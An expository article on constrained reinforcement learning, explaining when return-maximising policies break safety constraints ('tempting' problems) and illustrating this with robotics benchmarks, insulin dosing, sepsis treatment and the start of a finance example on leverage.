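Many successful trials on physical robots were unsafe. A policy trained with WoVR, which has no explicit safety constraint, completed 33 of 50 trials but touched the obstacle in 22 of those 33. The SafeDojo policy completed 38 trials and touched the obstacle in 3 of them.

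*SafeDojo* also reports tests on one simulated task with parts of the method removed. The full method completed the task in 60% of episodes and did so without a collision in 48%. Without the adaptive Lagrange multiplier, completion rose to 68% but safe completion fell to 46%. With unconstrained optimisation, both rates were lower than with the full method, at 40% and 34%. The paper attributes this to shortcuts near an obstacle, which can block the arm, loosen its grip or knock the target away. Its introduction calls task progress and collision avoidance "inherently conflicting objectives", which seems too strong given that removing the constraint made the robot worse at both.

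## When maximising return breaks the safety constraint

Training that ignores the constraint aims for the policy with the highest return, so whether the constraint is met depends on whether that policy's expected total cost is within the budget. A correlation between safety and return covers many policies, including many that training would never converge to. Liu and colleagues offer a more direct test, which compares the highest-return policy that meets the constraint with every policy that earns more.

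### Tempting policies

Write π* for the optimal policy, which has the highest return among feasible policies. Liu and colleagues call a policy π tempting if

J_r(π) > J_r(π*)

and they call a problem tempting if it has at least one such policy.

Every tempting policy violates the constraint. A tempting policy π′ has a higher return than π*, so J_r(π′) > J_r(π*). No feasible policy has a higher return than π*, so π′ is not feasible, which means J_c(π′) > κ.

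Not every policy that violates the safety constraint earns a high return. A warehouse robot that hits a worker and also drops the parcel violates a constraint that allows no collisions, but it earns no reward. Training to maximise return would discard that policy even without the constraint.

If a problem has no tempting policies, then J_r(π) ≤ J_r(π*) for every policy π, feasible or not. The optimal policy π* therefore also maximises return, and the constraint does not lower the maximum return. Liu and colleagues conclude that such a problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises return and ignores the constraint.

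This reduction can fail when policies tie for the highest return. Suppose two actions both have a reward of 10, one with a cost of 0 and the other with a cost of 1, and the cost budget is 0.1. Neither action is tempting, but an agent that maximises only reward may choose either. To guarantee a feasible policy, the agent must choose the return maximiser with the lowest cost, so it still has to measure cost.

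Near-ties cause a similar difficulty in practice because training usually finds only an approximately optimal policy. If the unsafe action had a reward of 9.99, the problem would still not be tempting, but an algorithm that stops within 0.01 of the maximum could return the unsafe action.

### Why the best policy spends the whole budget

In a tempting problem, the optimal policy's expected total cost is exactly κ if policies can be mixed. Liu and colleagues prove this by showing how to improve any feasible policy whose expected total cost is below κ.

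Suppose π* has a cost below κ, and let π′ be a tempting policy, whose cost must be above κ. Define

α = (κ − J_c(π*)) / (J_c(π′) − J_c(π*))

which lies between 0 and 1. At the start of each episode, follow π′ with probability α and π* otherwise, and keep to that choice until the episode ends. The expected cost of the mixture is

α J_c(π′) + (1 − α) J_c(π*) = κ

so the mixture is feasible. Its expected return is

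α J_r(π′) + (1 − α) J_r(π*) > J_r(π*)

because π′ earns more than π*. A feasible policy therefore beats π*, which contradicts the assumption that π* was optimal.

The delivery van from the previous section shows the effect. Its slow policy returns 4.98 per trip with 0.01 expected crashes, and its fast policy returns 9.8 with 0.1. Suppose these are the only two policies and the budget is 0.05 crashes per trip. The slow policy is 0.04 below the budget, and the fast policy adds 0.09 crashes per trip, so α = 0.04/0.09 = 4/9. If the van drives fast on four trips out of nine, it averages exactly 0.05 crashes per trip and returns about 7.12.

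The van has to keep track of whether it is driving fast or slowly during each trip, but an ordinary policy depends only on the current state. Liu and colleagues therefore enlarge the set of policies by adding a variable drawn at random at the start of the episode and then held fixed. They say this is unnecessary in most environments. Altman's result supports this claim when there are finitely many states, because some optimal policy then follows the same rule at every step and needs no such memory.

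Without randomisation, the conclusion can fail. If the operator must permanently choose one of the van's two policies, the best feasible choice is to drive slowly, which uses only a fifth of the budget. The fast policy still earns a higher return, but it exceeds the budget.

A method that raises cost towards the budget, as Fan and colleagues' does, is therefore behaving as the problem specifies. Any cost up to κ satisfies the constraint equally well, and in a tempting problem a policy whose cost is below κ can gain return by raising it. A designer who would prefer fewer crashes has to lower the budget, and the optimal policy will then use all of the lower budget for as long as the problem remains tempting.

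A policy that crashes as often as the constraint allows also has no margin for error. If the fast policy's true crash rate were 0.12 instead of 0.1, the same mixture would average about 0.059 crashes per trip and break the constraint.

### Moving the budget

Whether a problem is tempting depends on the budget κ as well as the task. Let c_min be the lowest expected cost among policies that maximise return. If some policy is feasible, the problem is tempting exactly when κ < c_min.

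If the cost limit κ is at least c_min, the lowest cost of any return maximiser, then some return maximiser is feasible and no policy earns more. If κ is below c_min, every return maximiser is tempting, meaning that it breaks the safety constraint but earns more than the best feasible policy.

In the warehouse, the return maximiser always drives on, and its expected cost is 0.01. The problem is therefore tempting with a budget of 0.005 but not with a budget of 0.02, although the larger budget doesn't make the robot any safer.

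A high enough budget stops a problem from being tempting when costs are bounded, but if some policy that maximises return has a cost of zero, no budget of zero or more can make the problem tempting. Liu and colleagues' claim that one can always tune the budget to change whether a problem is tempting therefore seems slightly too strong.

### Why correlation does not settle the question

Two small examples show that the sign of the correlation can be misleading. In each, the episode ends after the agent chooses one action, and the budget is 0.1. The correlation weights all actions equally.

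| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions (reward, cost) | (8, 0), (9, 0.3), (1, 0.6), (0, 0.6) | (10, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0), (8, 0.5), (9, 0.5) |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Average cost | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| Covariance of reward and cost | −0.8625 | 0.54 |
| Correlation of reward and cost | about −0.86 | about 0.56 |
| Highest-reward action | (9, 0.3), unsafe | (10, 0), safe |
| Best feasible return | 8⅓ | 10 |

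In Task A, costly actions usually earn little, so safety and return are strongly correlated. But an agent that maximises return picks the action with a reward of 9, which costs three times the budget. The best policy within the budget takes that action one time in three and the action with a reward of 8 otherwise. Its average cost is exactly the budget of 0.1, and its average return is 8⅓.

In Task B, actions with higher costs usually earn more, so safety and return are anti-correlated. But the agent picks the action with the highest reward, 10, which has no cost. Task B is therefore not tempting at any budget, because maximising return never breaks the safety constraint.

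The low-reward actions account for both results. They affect the correlation between reward and cost, but an agent that maximises return never chooses them. Without the two lowest-reward actions, the correlation in Task A becomes 1, since only (8, 0) and (9, 0.3) remain. In Task B, removing the two actions with a reward of 1 changes the correlation from 0.56 to about −0.87.

A stronger correlation would not help unless it were perfect. Giving Task A an extra action with a reward of −1,000 and a cost of 300 brings the correlation to about −0.99997, but the return maximiser is still unsafe and the best feasible return is still 8⅓. The policy with the highest return is guaranteed to have the lowest cost only if the correlation is exactly −1 and is calculated with weight on every policy.

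### Temptation in recorded data

To tell whether a real task is tempting, researchers need to know the best feasible return, which is usually what they are trying to find. The returns of recorded episodes offer a rough substitute. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) call a dataset ε-reducible for a cost threshold κ, where ε is the highest return among episodes with total cost at most κ minus the highest return among episodes with total cost at least κ.

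For instance, if the best episode within budget returned 80 and the best one over budget returned 95, ε would be −15. An agent that copied the most rewarding behaviour would then probably break the constraint. When ε is positive, the most rewarding episode is within budget, so ordinary offline reinforcement learning is more likely to be safe.

This measure is related to temptation, but temptation compares the expected returns of policies, while ε compares single episodes, so one episode with high reward and low cost from a lucky start can raise ε. Liu and colleagues therefore warn against relying on ε for noisy data or highly random tasks. They also say that its values are comparable only within one task. *FAWAC* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses "tempting datasets" more narrowly, for data in which most episodes have high reward but are unsafe.

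To test the measure, Liu and colleagues trained three standard offline algorithms, which ignore cost, on data from two simulated robots rewarded for running fast. They then deleted the over-budget episodes with the highest rewards, which made ε positive, and trained again. The table gives cost as a multiple of the budget, so values above 1 violate the constraint.

| Algorithm | Ant-Run, full data | Ant-Run, reduced | Drone-Run, full data | Drone-Run, reduced |
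|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 2.47 | 0.91 | 4.69 | 1.03 |
| BCQ | 5.39 | 1.19 | 3.01 | 0.51 |
| BEAR | 1.69 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

Five of the six policies trained on the full data were unsafe. After the deletion, two were unsafe, both by a small margin. The deletion also usually lowered reward, although the Decision Transformer's reward on Drone-Run rose from 49 to 64, on a scale where 100 is the reward of the best recorded episode.

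These results support the idea that standard offline algorithms are safer when the best recorded episodes are safe. But deleting episodes does not change the task, so an agent acting in the environment could rediscover the rewarding unsafe behaviour. A positive ε therefore does not rule out temptation in the task itself.

### Return against cost in five tasks

The same paper plots total reward against total cost for five tasks in which simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" run along a track or around a circle. In most tasks, the highest reward at a given cost tends to rise with cost. The trend is weak in Car-Run. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the task's simple dynamics and environment, where the constraint hardly keeps the agent from a high reward.

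Their results for trained policies agree. BC-Safe imitates only the recorded episodes within budget. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), the paper's own method, chooses actions to match a target return and a target cost. DT-Cost receives the same targets but lacks CDT's additional training techniques. Each cell gives reward on the scale described above, followed by cost as a multiple of the budget.

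| Task | BC-Safe | CDT | DT-Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 80.6; 0.64 | 89.8; 0.83 | 91.7; 1.32 |
| Car-Circle | 78.2; 0.74 | 89.5; 0.85 | 89.1; 2.14 |
| Car-Run | 97.2; 0.01 | 99.0; 0.45 | 100.7; 11.83 |
| Drone-Circle | 66.5; 0.56 | 73.0; 0.88 | 78.1; 2.38 |
| Drone-Run | 32.7; 0.00 | 63.6; 0.58 | 72.3; 4.43 |

In Car-Run, BC-Safe earns only about three points less reward than DT-Cost, which reaches nearly twelve times the safety limit. In Drone-Run, the gap is about forty points, but CDT recovers most of it while staying within the limit, so safety does not require most of that loss.

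How Liu and colleagues collected the data also affects the plots. They trained an agent under a gradually increasing cost limit so the episodes would cover a wide range of costs and rewards. They then divided the plot into a grid and kept a fixed number of episodes per cell. A correlation computed over the remaining episodes would partly reflect the grid, which is another reason to look at the highest rewards instead.

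### High scores from unsafe policies

DSRL, a larger benchmark for offline safe reinforcement learning, has 38 tasks: 21 from SafetyGymnasium, 8 from BulletSafetyGym and 9 driving tasks from MetaDrive. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) uses it to test TraC, a method that learns to produce safe, rewarding episodes and to avoid unsafe or unrewarding ones.

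One paper warns that the high average rewards of some rival methods often come from unsafe policies. For example, CDT averages a reward of 0.42 on the MetaDrive tasks, where rewards range roughly from 0 to 1. Two of its nine policies, with rewards of 0.87 and 0.88, violate the safety constraint. Without them, the average falls to 0.29.

Gong and colleagues also report results for plain imitation of all the recorded episodes and for imitation of only the safe ones, again expressing cost as a multiple of the budget.

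| Group | All episodes: reward; cost | Safe episodes only: reward; cost | TraC: reward; cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.46; 3.03 | 0.34; 0.75 | 0.40; 0.92 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.64; 3.36 | 0.52; 0.82 | 0.61; 0.52 |
| MetaDrive | 0.42; 2.06 | 0.18; 0.58 | 0.53; 0.55 |

Leaving out the unsafe episodes lowered reward in 32 of the 38 tasks, though some of the drop may come from having less data to imitate. In two speed-limit tasks, one with a two-legged walker and one with an ant, reward stayed the same while the safety cost fell from nearly four times the budget to well below it.

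On MetaDrive, TraC earned more reward than imitation of all episodes and incurred about a quarter of the safety cost. A conflict between safety and return among mediocre policies is therefore weak evidence of a conflict among the best available policies, for the same reason that the poor actions in Tasks A and B were misleading.

*Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of this conflict that arises during planning. Its method, SDGD, uses a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a short plan of states and actions. The model receives the cost limit as an input, so it tends to produce plans within that limit. A separate reward predictor then pushes each plan towards higher return.

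Pushing a plan towards higher return can make it unsafe. If high-reward episodes in the data also had high costs, the return predictor learns to favour features associated with both. Chen and colleagues therefore change the returns used to train it. The agent carries out only the first few steps of a plan before making a new one, so they subtract enough from the return of any recorded plan that incurs a cost in those steps to rank it below every plan with a safe start.

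The table shows the results on the MetaDrive tasks at four increasing weights on the reward predictor, with a weak and a strong influence from the cost limit.

| Influence of the cost limit | Reward at increasing reward weights | Cost at increasing reward weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.39, 0.42, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.14, 0.39, 0.78, 1.84 |
| Strong | 0.41, 0.43, 0.35, 0.31 | 0.11, 0.16, 0.18, 0.21 |

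When the cost limit had a weak influence, putting more weight on reward raised both reward and cost until the policy broke the constraint. The last increase in weight raised reward by only 0.02 but more than doubled the cost. When the limit had a strong influence, the policy stayed well within it, but the two largest weights on reward lowered reward.

Chen and colleagues compared SDGD with seven other methods on all 38 DSRL tasks. They set a total-cost limit of 10, which is stricter than most of the benchmark's usual limits.

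| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 0.46 | 6.72 | 2 |
| CDT | 0.41 | 2.61 | 16 |
| FISOR | 0.35 | 1.90 | 27 |
| CAPS | 0.35 | 1.66 | 21 |
| SDGD | 0.33 | 0.70 | 36 |
| TREBI | 0.28 | 1.94 | 15 |
| CPQ | 0.20 | 7.54 | 14 |
| CCAC | 0.18 | 5.38 | 20 |

COptiDICE had the highest average reward but stayed within the limit on the fewest tasks. Yet the correlation between average reward and average cost across the eight methods is about −0.25, because CPQ and CCAC combined low reward with high cost. As in Task A, the correlation suggests that safety and return go together, even though the method with the highest reward is unsafe.

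The results for individual tasks are clearer. In 27 of the 38 tasks, the method with the highest reward exceeded the limit. This does not prove that all 27 are tempting, since there may be a safe policy with higher reward that none of the eight methods found. Some of the violations would also fall within a looser limit.

The designers of these tasks appear to have built in a conflict between safety and return. In the Run tasks, the agent earns reward for speed and incurs a cost for going too fast. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region. The figure of 27 out of 38 is therefore not an estimate of how often safety and return conflict outside benchmarks.

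It makes sense to design benchmark tasks so that maximising return breaks the safety constraint, because otherwise an algorithm that ignored cost could do as well as one built to respect it. Liu and colleagues consider only tempting problems in their work on temptation for the same reason. How common such problems are in practice depends on what people reward and what they count as harm in each application.

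## Cases from healthcare

In medicine, the reward usually measures some aspect of the patient's health, but the policy with the highest return can still be unsafe. In insulin dosing, a dangerous policy can earn a higher return than a safe one even when the reward looks sensible. In sepsis treatment, the goals of safety and survival largely coincide, but hospital records often contain too little information to show which treatments are safe.

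### Insulin and low blood sugar

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, a hormone that helps cells absorb glucose from the blood, so they have to inject it. Too small a dose leaves blood glucose high, while too large a dose causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, coma and death. The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) sets the threshold for severe hypoglycaemia at 54 mg/dL.

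Suppose the reward is minus the average distance of blood glucose from 110 mg/dL, and the cost is the share of time it spends below 54. One treatment plan holds glucose at 150, for a return of −40. Another holds it at 110 for 95% of the time and at 50 for the other 5%, for a return of −0.05 × 60 = −3. The second plan has a much higher return, but it leaves the patient severely hypoglycaemic for an average of 72 minutes a day.

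The safer of these two plans has the lower return. A plan that held glucose at exactly 110 would be the safest and have the highest return, but meals, exercise and the slow action of insulin make that unrealistic.

A large enough penalty can reverse the ranking. If the designer subtracts p times the share of time below 54, the second plan returns −3 − 0.05p, which is lower than the safe plan's −40 only when p is above 37/0.05 = 740. If the best safe plan for another patient holds glucose at 200, its return is −90, and p has to be above 87/0.05 = 1,740. A penalty of 1,000 would protect the first patient but not the second. To set the penalty correctly, the designer has to know how well safe treatment can work for each patient.

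A budget on time below 54 does not depend on the alternative. With a budget of 1%, neither patient could follow the dangerous plan every day. But because the budget limits only the average, the first patient could still follow it one day in five, for a return of −32.6.

More careful measures of glucose control can have the same weakness. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, use a reward that penalises low glucose twice as heavily as high glucose. With b as glucose in mmol/L, the reward for one measurement is

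r = −(b − 6)²/5 if b < 6, and −(b − 6)²/10 otherwise

The target of 6 mmol/L is about 108 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues evaluate policies with the Risk Index, a clinical measure that also rises faster for low glucose than for high glucose. The table applies these measures to the example.

| Measure | Constant 150 | Constant 200 | 110, with 5% of time at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus average distance from 110 | −40 | −90 | −3 |
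| Average reward of Thomas and colleagues | −0.54 | −2.60 | −0.11 |
| Average Risk Index (lower is better) | 2.9 | 11.6 | 1.1 |
| Time between 70 and 180 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Time below 54 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The dangerous plan does best on the first three measures, including the Risk Index, because 95% of the day at an almost ideal level outweighs the time at 50. On time in range, it ranks below a constant level of 150 but above a constant 200. It ranks last only on time below 54.

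Even with a limit on low glucose, the reward or a second constraint has to discourage high glucose. A patient who took no insulin would probably stay within the limit while their glucose rose to harmful levels.

### A safety test for insulin doses

A reward that penalises hypoglycaemia can also fail when the algorithm has too little data to estimate the reward well. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues address this problem with what they call Seldonian algorithms in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019).

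The user supplies a function g that measures undesirable behaviour, with g(θ) > 0 when policy θ is unacceptable, and a maximum failure probability δ. If D is the data and a(D) is the policy that algorithm a produces from it, the algorithm must satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability here is over datasets, not patient outcomes. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm may return an unacceptable policy for at most one dataset in twenty. A chance constraint instead limits how often a given policy causes harm.

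A typical Seldonian algorithm splits its data in two. It uses the first part to find a candidate policy with a high predicted return that also seems likely to be safe. It then runs a safety test on the second part, which gives n estimates of g for that candidate. The candidate passes if

mean + t × (standard deviation) / √n ≤ 0

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ and n. The left-hand side is an upper confidence bound on g. If it is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the current policy stays in place. The test needs its own data because the candidate may have looked safe in the first part by luck.

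Suppose the estimates of g have a mean of −4 minutes of low glucose a day, relative to the current treatment, and a standard deviation of 20 minutes. With δ = 0.05 and 45 estimates, the bound is −4 + 1.68 × 20/√45, or about +1.0, so the candidate fails. With 180 estimates, the bound is about −1.5, so the candidate passes. The mean is the same in both cases, but with only 45 estimates there is too much chance that the new policy is worse than the current treatment.

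This test does not use return, so a higher predicted return cannot make up for weak evidence of safety. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* explains that the user only needs to recognise hypoglycaemia in a record of someone's blood glucose, and doesn't need to know which doses cause it.

In the diabetes experiment, a policy sets the insulin dose before each meal with a standard formula:

dose = (glucose − target glucose) / CF + (grams of carbohydrate) / CR

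A doctor normally chooses the two personal settings, CF and CR, and adjusts them every three to six months. A lower CR means larger doses. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, the second term is 6 units of insulin when CR is 10 and about 7 when it is 8.5.

The reward penalised both high and low glucose, and a separate signal measured only low glucose. A new policy counted as safe if it did not increase low glucose compared with the doctor's initial settings. The researchers compared their algorithm with a standard one that had no safety test and chose the policy with the highest estimated return.

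Across 200 simulated trials, the standard algorithm often chose policies that made low blood sugar more frequent, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never chose such a policy, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

The 2017 version of the work describes a set-up with one simulated adult and 27 candidate policies, each of which drew its settings from a quarter of the doctor's initial range. To estimate a candidate's performance, the algorithm relied on the days when the settings fell within that quarter. Six months of records therefore provided only about 45 relevant days per candidate. With so few candidates, the algorithm could test all of them on the same data at a stricter confidence level instead of splitting the data.

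With about 75 days of data, the standard algorithm was already safe in at least 95% of trials. The Seldonian algorithm began to return new policies frequently only after 100 to 150 days, so the guarantee delayed improvement by a month or two. That delay seems a small drawback, since a doctor using the standard algorithm could not know that 75 days was enough for a particular patient.

In the *Science* results, the standard algorithm's unsafe policies also had a lower return than the initial policy, so this experiment does not clearly show a conflict between safety and return. The algorithm chose those policies because it overestimated their return, not because hypoglycaemia earned a high reward. A separate safety test can therefore be useful even when the two objectives agree. The paper also refers to another example in which they conflict.

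The guarantee is relative to the doctor's initial settings, so if those cause frequent hypoglycaemia, a policy that causes just as much can pass. Thomas and colleagues describe a variant with an absolute limit. The guarantee also relies on the t-test's assumption that averages are approximately normally distributed, which may be false in small samples, so they call the algorithm "quasi-Seldonian". Bounds that avoid this assumption usually need much more data.

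### Constraints on unfamiliar patients

A policy can satisfy its constraint for one patient and violate it for another, because people differ in how they absorb and respond to insulin. Kwon and colleagues tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated patients with type 1 and type 2 diabetes. The agent recommended insulin doses and meals. Its reward and cost were calculated from predicted glucose, with low values weighted more heavily, and the cost also discouraged frequent interventions.

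Each policy was trained on a single patient of a given age group and diabetes type, then tested on patients it had not seen. The targets were to keep glucose in range more than 80% of the time and the Risk Index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average for the training patients, but none did for the unseen patients. Those seven lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range, and their average Risk Index rose from about 4 to about 6. The eighth performed badly on both groups.

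Time in range and the Risk Index got worse together, so these results do not suggest that the algorithms performed better by taking risks. The policies had learned to treat one patient, and the constraint covered only that patient. A safety filter that predicts glucose and discourages risky recommendations raised time in range by up to 14 points, but helped little when the underlying policy was poor.

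Training on one patient is a severe test, and a developer would presumably use more, but real patients probably differ in ways no simulator includes. Kwon and colleagues mention that unannounced meals and acute stress could invalidate the filter's predictions.

### Sepsis and the survival reward

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors often give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but they still disagree about the best doses.

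Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, while death has a cost of 1. Every episode ends in either survival or death, so without discounting

J_c(π) = 1 − J_r(π)

Kushwaha and colleagues illustrate treatment planning with a maximum dose and a limit on the probability of death. With the reward used here, the probability of death is again a constant minus return, so the policy with the highest return is also the safest. Therefore, only the dose limit can change which policy is best.

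Discounting can still favour a faster but riskier plan, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world. Suppose one treatment plan leads to discharge after five steps with 80% survival, and another after ten steps with 95% survival, and the only reward is 1 at discharge. With γ = 0.9, the faster plan has an expected return of 0.9⁵ × 0.80 = 0.47, and the safer plan has 0.9¹⁰ × 0.95 = 0.33. With γ = 0.99, the safer plan is better, at 0.86 against 0.76.

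Even without discounting, an algorithm has to estimate survival from hospital records. Suppose an unusual dose has a true survival rate of 70%, and doctors have given it to four similar patients. The chance that all four survived is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If there are five such doses, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 75%. An algorithm that selects the dose with the highest recorded survival rate would then choose that one over a standard dose with 90% survival among thousands of patients.

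Abrupt dose changes can also appear beneficial when the records omit the reason for them. For example, a doctor may stop a vasopressor because the patient is recovering. If the records do not capture the signs of recovery that the doctor saw, stopping the drug will appear to improve survival. An agent might then recommend stopping it for patients who still need it.

In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a well-known agent for this task that was rewarded for good patient outcomes. They later reviewed its safety with the University of York, using AMLAS, a method for assessing machine learning systems. *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a University of York blog post by Paul Festor and Matthieu Komorowski of Imperial, reports that the review found a hazard: no fixed rule stopped the agent from recommending obviously dangerous treatment.

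The doctors on the team could not specify the ideal dose for each patient, but they could identify extreme errors. Giving more fluid to a patient who already has too much is harmful, and so is leaving very low blood pressure untreated. The team added penalties for extreme underdosing and overdosing of either treatment, then retrained the agent.

According to the University of York, the new agent made fewer unsafe recommendations than either the original agent or human clinicians, while expected patient survival remained high. The post gives no figures. If the estimates of survival are right, the agent did not need extreme doses to achieve a high return, which fits the view that safe treatment and patient survival largely go together. The penalties supplied medical knowledge that the agent could not reliably learn from the records.

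This is good evidence that a penalty can help when people can list the dangerous actions in advance, but weaker evidence that the agent is safe. The researchers counted unsafe recommendations using much the same definitions they had built into the penalties, so an improvement on that count is unsurprising. Penalties also only discourage dangerous doses, and the hazard was that no rule prevented them.

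Penalising underdosing as well as overdosing avoids the common mistake of assuming that withholding treatment is safe. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, warn that excessive safety constraints can make a system less safe overall. A strict limit on vasopressors, for instance, could leave a patient's blood pressure fatally low.

### Medical dead-ends

A fatal treatment error may happen days before the patient dies. If doctors treat a patient for 72 hours and make a decision every four hours, they make 18 decisions, but a reward based on survival gives the agent only one signal, at the end. The agent has to work out which decisions mattered.

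*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) focuses on identifying treatments to avoid rather than finding the best one. It defines a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. The unsafe event is entering such a state, which may happen long before death.

"Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments" (Fatemi et al., 2021) argues that, when data is limited, identifying treatments to avoid is a more realistic goal than finding the best treatment. An algorithm can advise against a treatment once it has enough evidence that the treatment usually ends badly, whereas showing that a treatment is the best requires knowing the outcomes of all the alternatives.

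The method learns two value functions, which estimate the total future reward after a treatment. Q_D uses a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise, and Q_R uses +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. Neither discounts future rewards.

With these rewards, −Q_D(s, a) is the probability of death if the patient receives treatment a in state s and the best possible treatment afterwards. Suppose a treatment has a 30% chance of leading to a dead-end, and otherwise leaves a 10% risk of death even with the best care. Then

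−Q_D(s, a) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

A dead-end is a state where Q_D is −1 for every treatment. Discounting would hide dead-ends because, with γ = 0.9, a certain death twelve steps later would have a value of about −0.28, the same as a 28% chance of immediate death.

Fatemi and colleagues then limit how often a policy may choose each treatment:

π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

In the example, the policy may choose the treatment at most 63% of the time. The rule that sets this limit provably satisfies a condition called treatment security: if a treatment leads to death or a dead-end with probability at least λ, the policy chooses it with probability at most 1 − λ.

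This is a rather weak safety rule. It still allows a policy to choose, one time in five, a treatment with an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end, even when a much safer alternative exists. A doctor would normally avoid that treatment. The risk estimates are probably more useful than the rule about how often to choose each treatment.

The researchers applied the method to records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They grouped treatments into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses and tested the method on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died.

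The method raised a red flag when the estimates for a state or treatment crossed chosen thresholds. Among patients who died, it flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It also flagged 2.7% of these patients as being in a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

Low false-positive rates can be misleading when most patients survive. If the 48-hour rates applied to the whole test group, the method would correctly flag about eight patients who died and wrongly flag about five who survived. A doctor who took the flag as proof that treatment was hopeless would be wrong about more than a third of the flagged patients.

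In theory, a dead-end has Q_D = −1, but the red flag uses a threshold of −0.25, partly because the estimates contain errors. Fatemi and colleagues warn that even a red flag does not mark a mathematical dead-end, and that nobody should use it to deny treatment.

Death is defined here as the last recorded point before an expected death, which can be when a patient asks to stop treatment or is disconnected from life support. Some apparent dead-ends may therefore reflect decisions to stop treatment rather than conditions that no treatment could have reversed.

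Before their first flag, patients who later died and those who survived had similar estimated risks. In both groups, the method rated the treatments patients received as less safe than the best five of the 25 options. This suggests that some deaths may have been avoidable but does not prove it, because the records may leave out factors that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

### Evidence from past records and clinical readiness

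Researchers cannot ethically let an untested agent experiment on patients, so they often use off-policy evaluation, which uses decisions made under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records that the new policy would have been more likely to produce.

The method cannot evaluate treatments that doctors never gave. It also becomes unreliable over long sequences, because the weight for a whole episode is the product of the weights for each decision. Suppose a new policy recommends one treatment at each step, and doctors chose that treatment half the time. The probability that a patient received the recommended treatment at all 18 steps is 0.5¹⁸, or about one in 262,000. Even if all 19,611 patients in the sepsis data had stayed for 18 steps, probably none would have received the recommended treatment at every step.

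If doctors agreed with the policy 90% of the time, about 15% of patients, or roughly 2,900, would match. Past records are therefore most informative about policies that are close to current practice, which have the least room to improve on it.

The insulin experiment avoided this multiplication because each day used a single pair of settings. Even so, the results varied so much from day to day that Thomas and colleagues simulated 44,000 days to map how return depended on the settings for one patient. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved the simulator they used as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing, so it is a reasonable place to look for dangerous policies before human trials, but it does not replace them.

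None of the studies above shows that a reinforcement learning policy improved the health of real patients. Thomas and colleagues present their diabetes results as a proof of principle and say the results do not justify deploying the learned policies. Fatemi and colleagues had not tested their method at another hospital or asked doctors to review its warnings. Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare* says the method is not for clinical use and that its effects on care and patient outcomes have not been studied.

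The Imperial team next observed doctors using the AI Clinician in a simulated intensive-care unit. This tests whether doctors notice bad recommendations or trust them too readily, which records cannot show. Kwon and colleagues likewise call for tests with real patient data and prospective clinical protocols.

*Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) cites a randomised clinical trial of learning-based decisions about mealtime insulin in adults with type 2 diabetes. Such a trial can show whether a policy helps patients on average, but severe hypoglycaemia may be too rare for a small trial to measure its risk precisely.

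## Cases from finance

In finance, the reward is usually money, and unsafe behaviour may harm the investor or somebody else. An investor's losses reduce the reward, but the policy with the highest growth can still carry a large risk of heavy losses. Harm to other traders may not reduce the reward, and is sometimes the source of the profit.

### How much to borrow

Suppose an investor holds one asset and can borrow to buy more of it. Leverage, L, is the value of the holding divided by the investor's wealth, so at L = 2 the investor has borrowed an amount equal to their wealth. The asset's expected price grows at 8% a year, which is called its drift, and its volatility is 20%. Borrowing is free, prices move continuously, and the investor keeps trading to hold L constant.

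If the reward is the change in the logarithm of wealth, the expected return per year is the log growth

g = 0.08L − (0.2L)²/2 = 0.08L − 0.02L²

Volatility lowers growth because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. For example, a 20% gain followed by a 20% loss leaves 96% of the starting wealth.

Let the cost be 1 if the investor ever loses half of the starting wealth. Log wealth is a random walk with drift g and variance 0.04L² per year. When g is positive, the chance that such a walk ever falls by d is exp(−2gd/0.04L²). Losing half means a fall of d = ln 2, so the chance is

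0.5^(2g/0.04L²) = 0.5^(4/L − 1)

| Leverage | Log growth per year | Chance of ever losing half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 6% | 12.5% |
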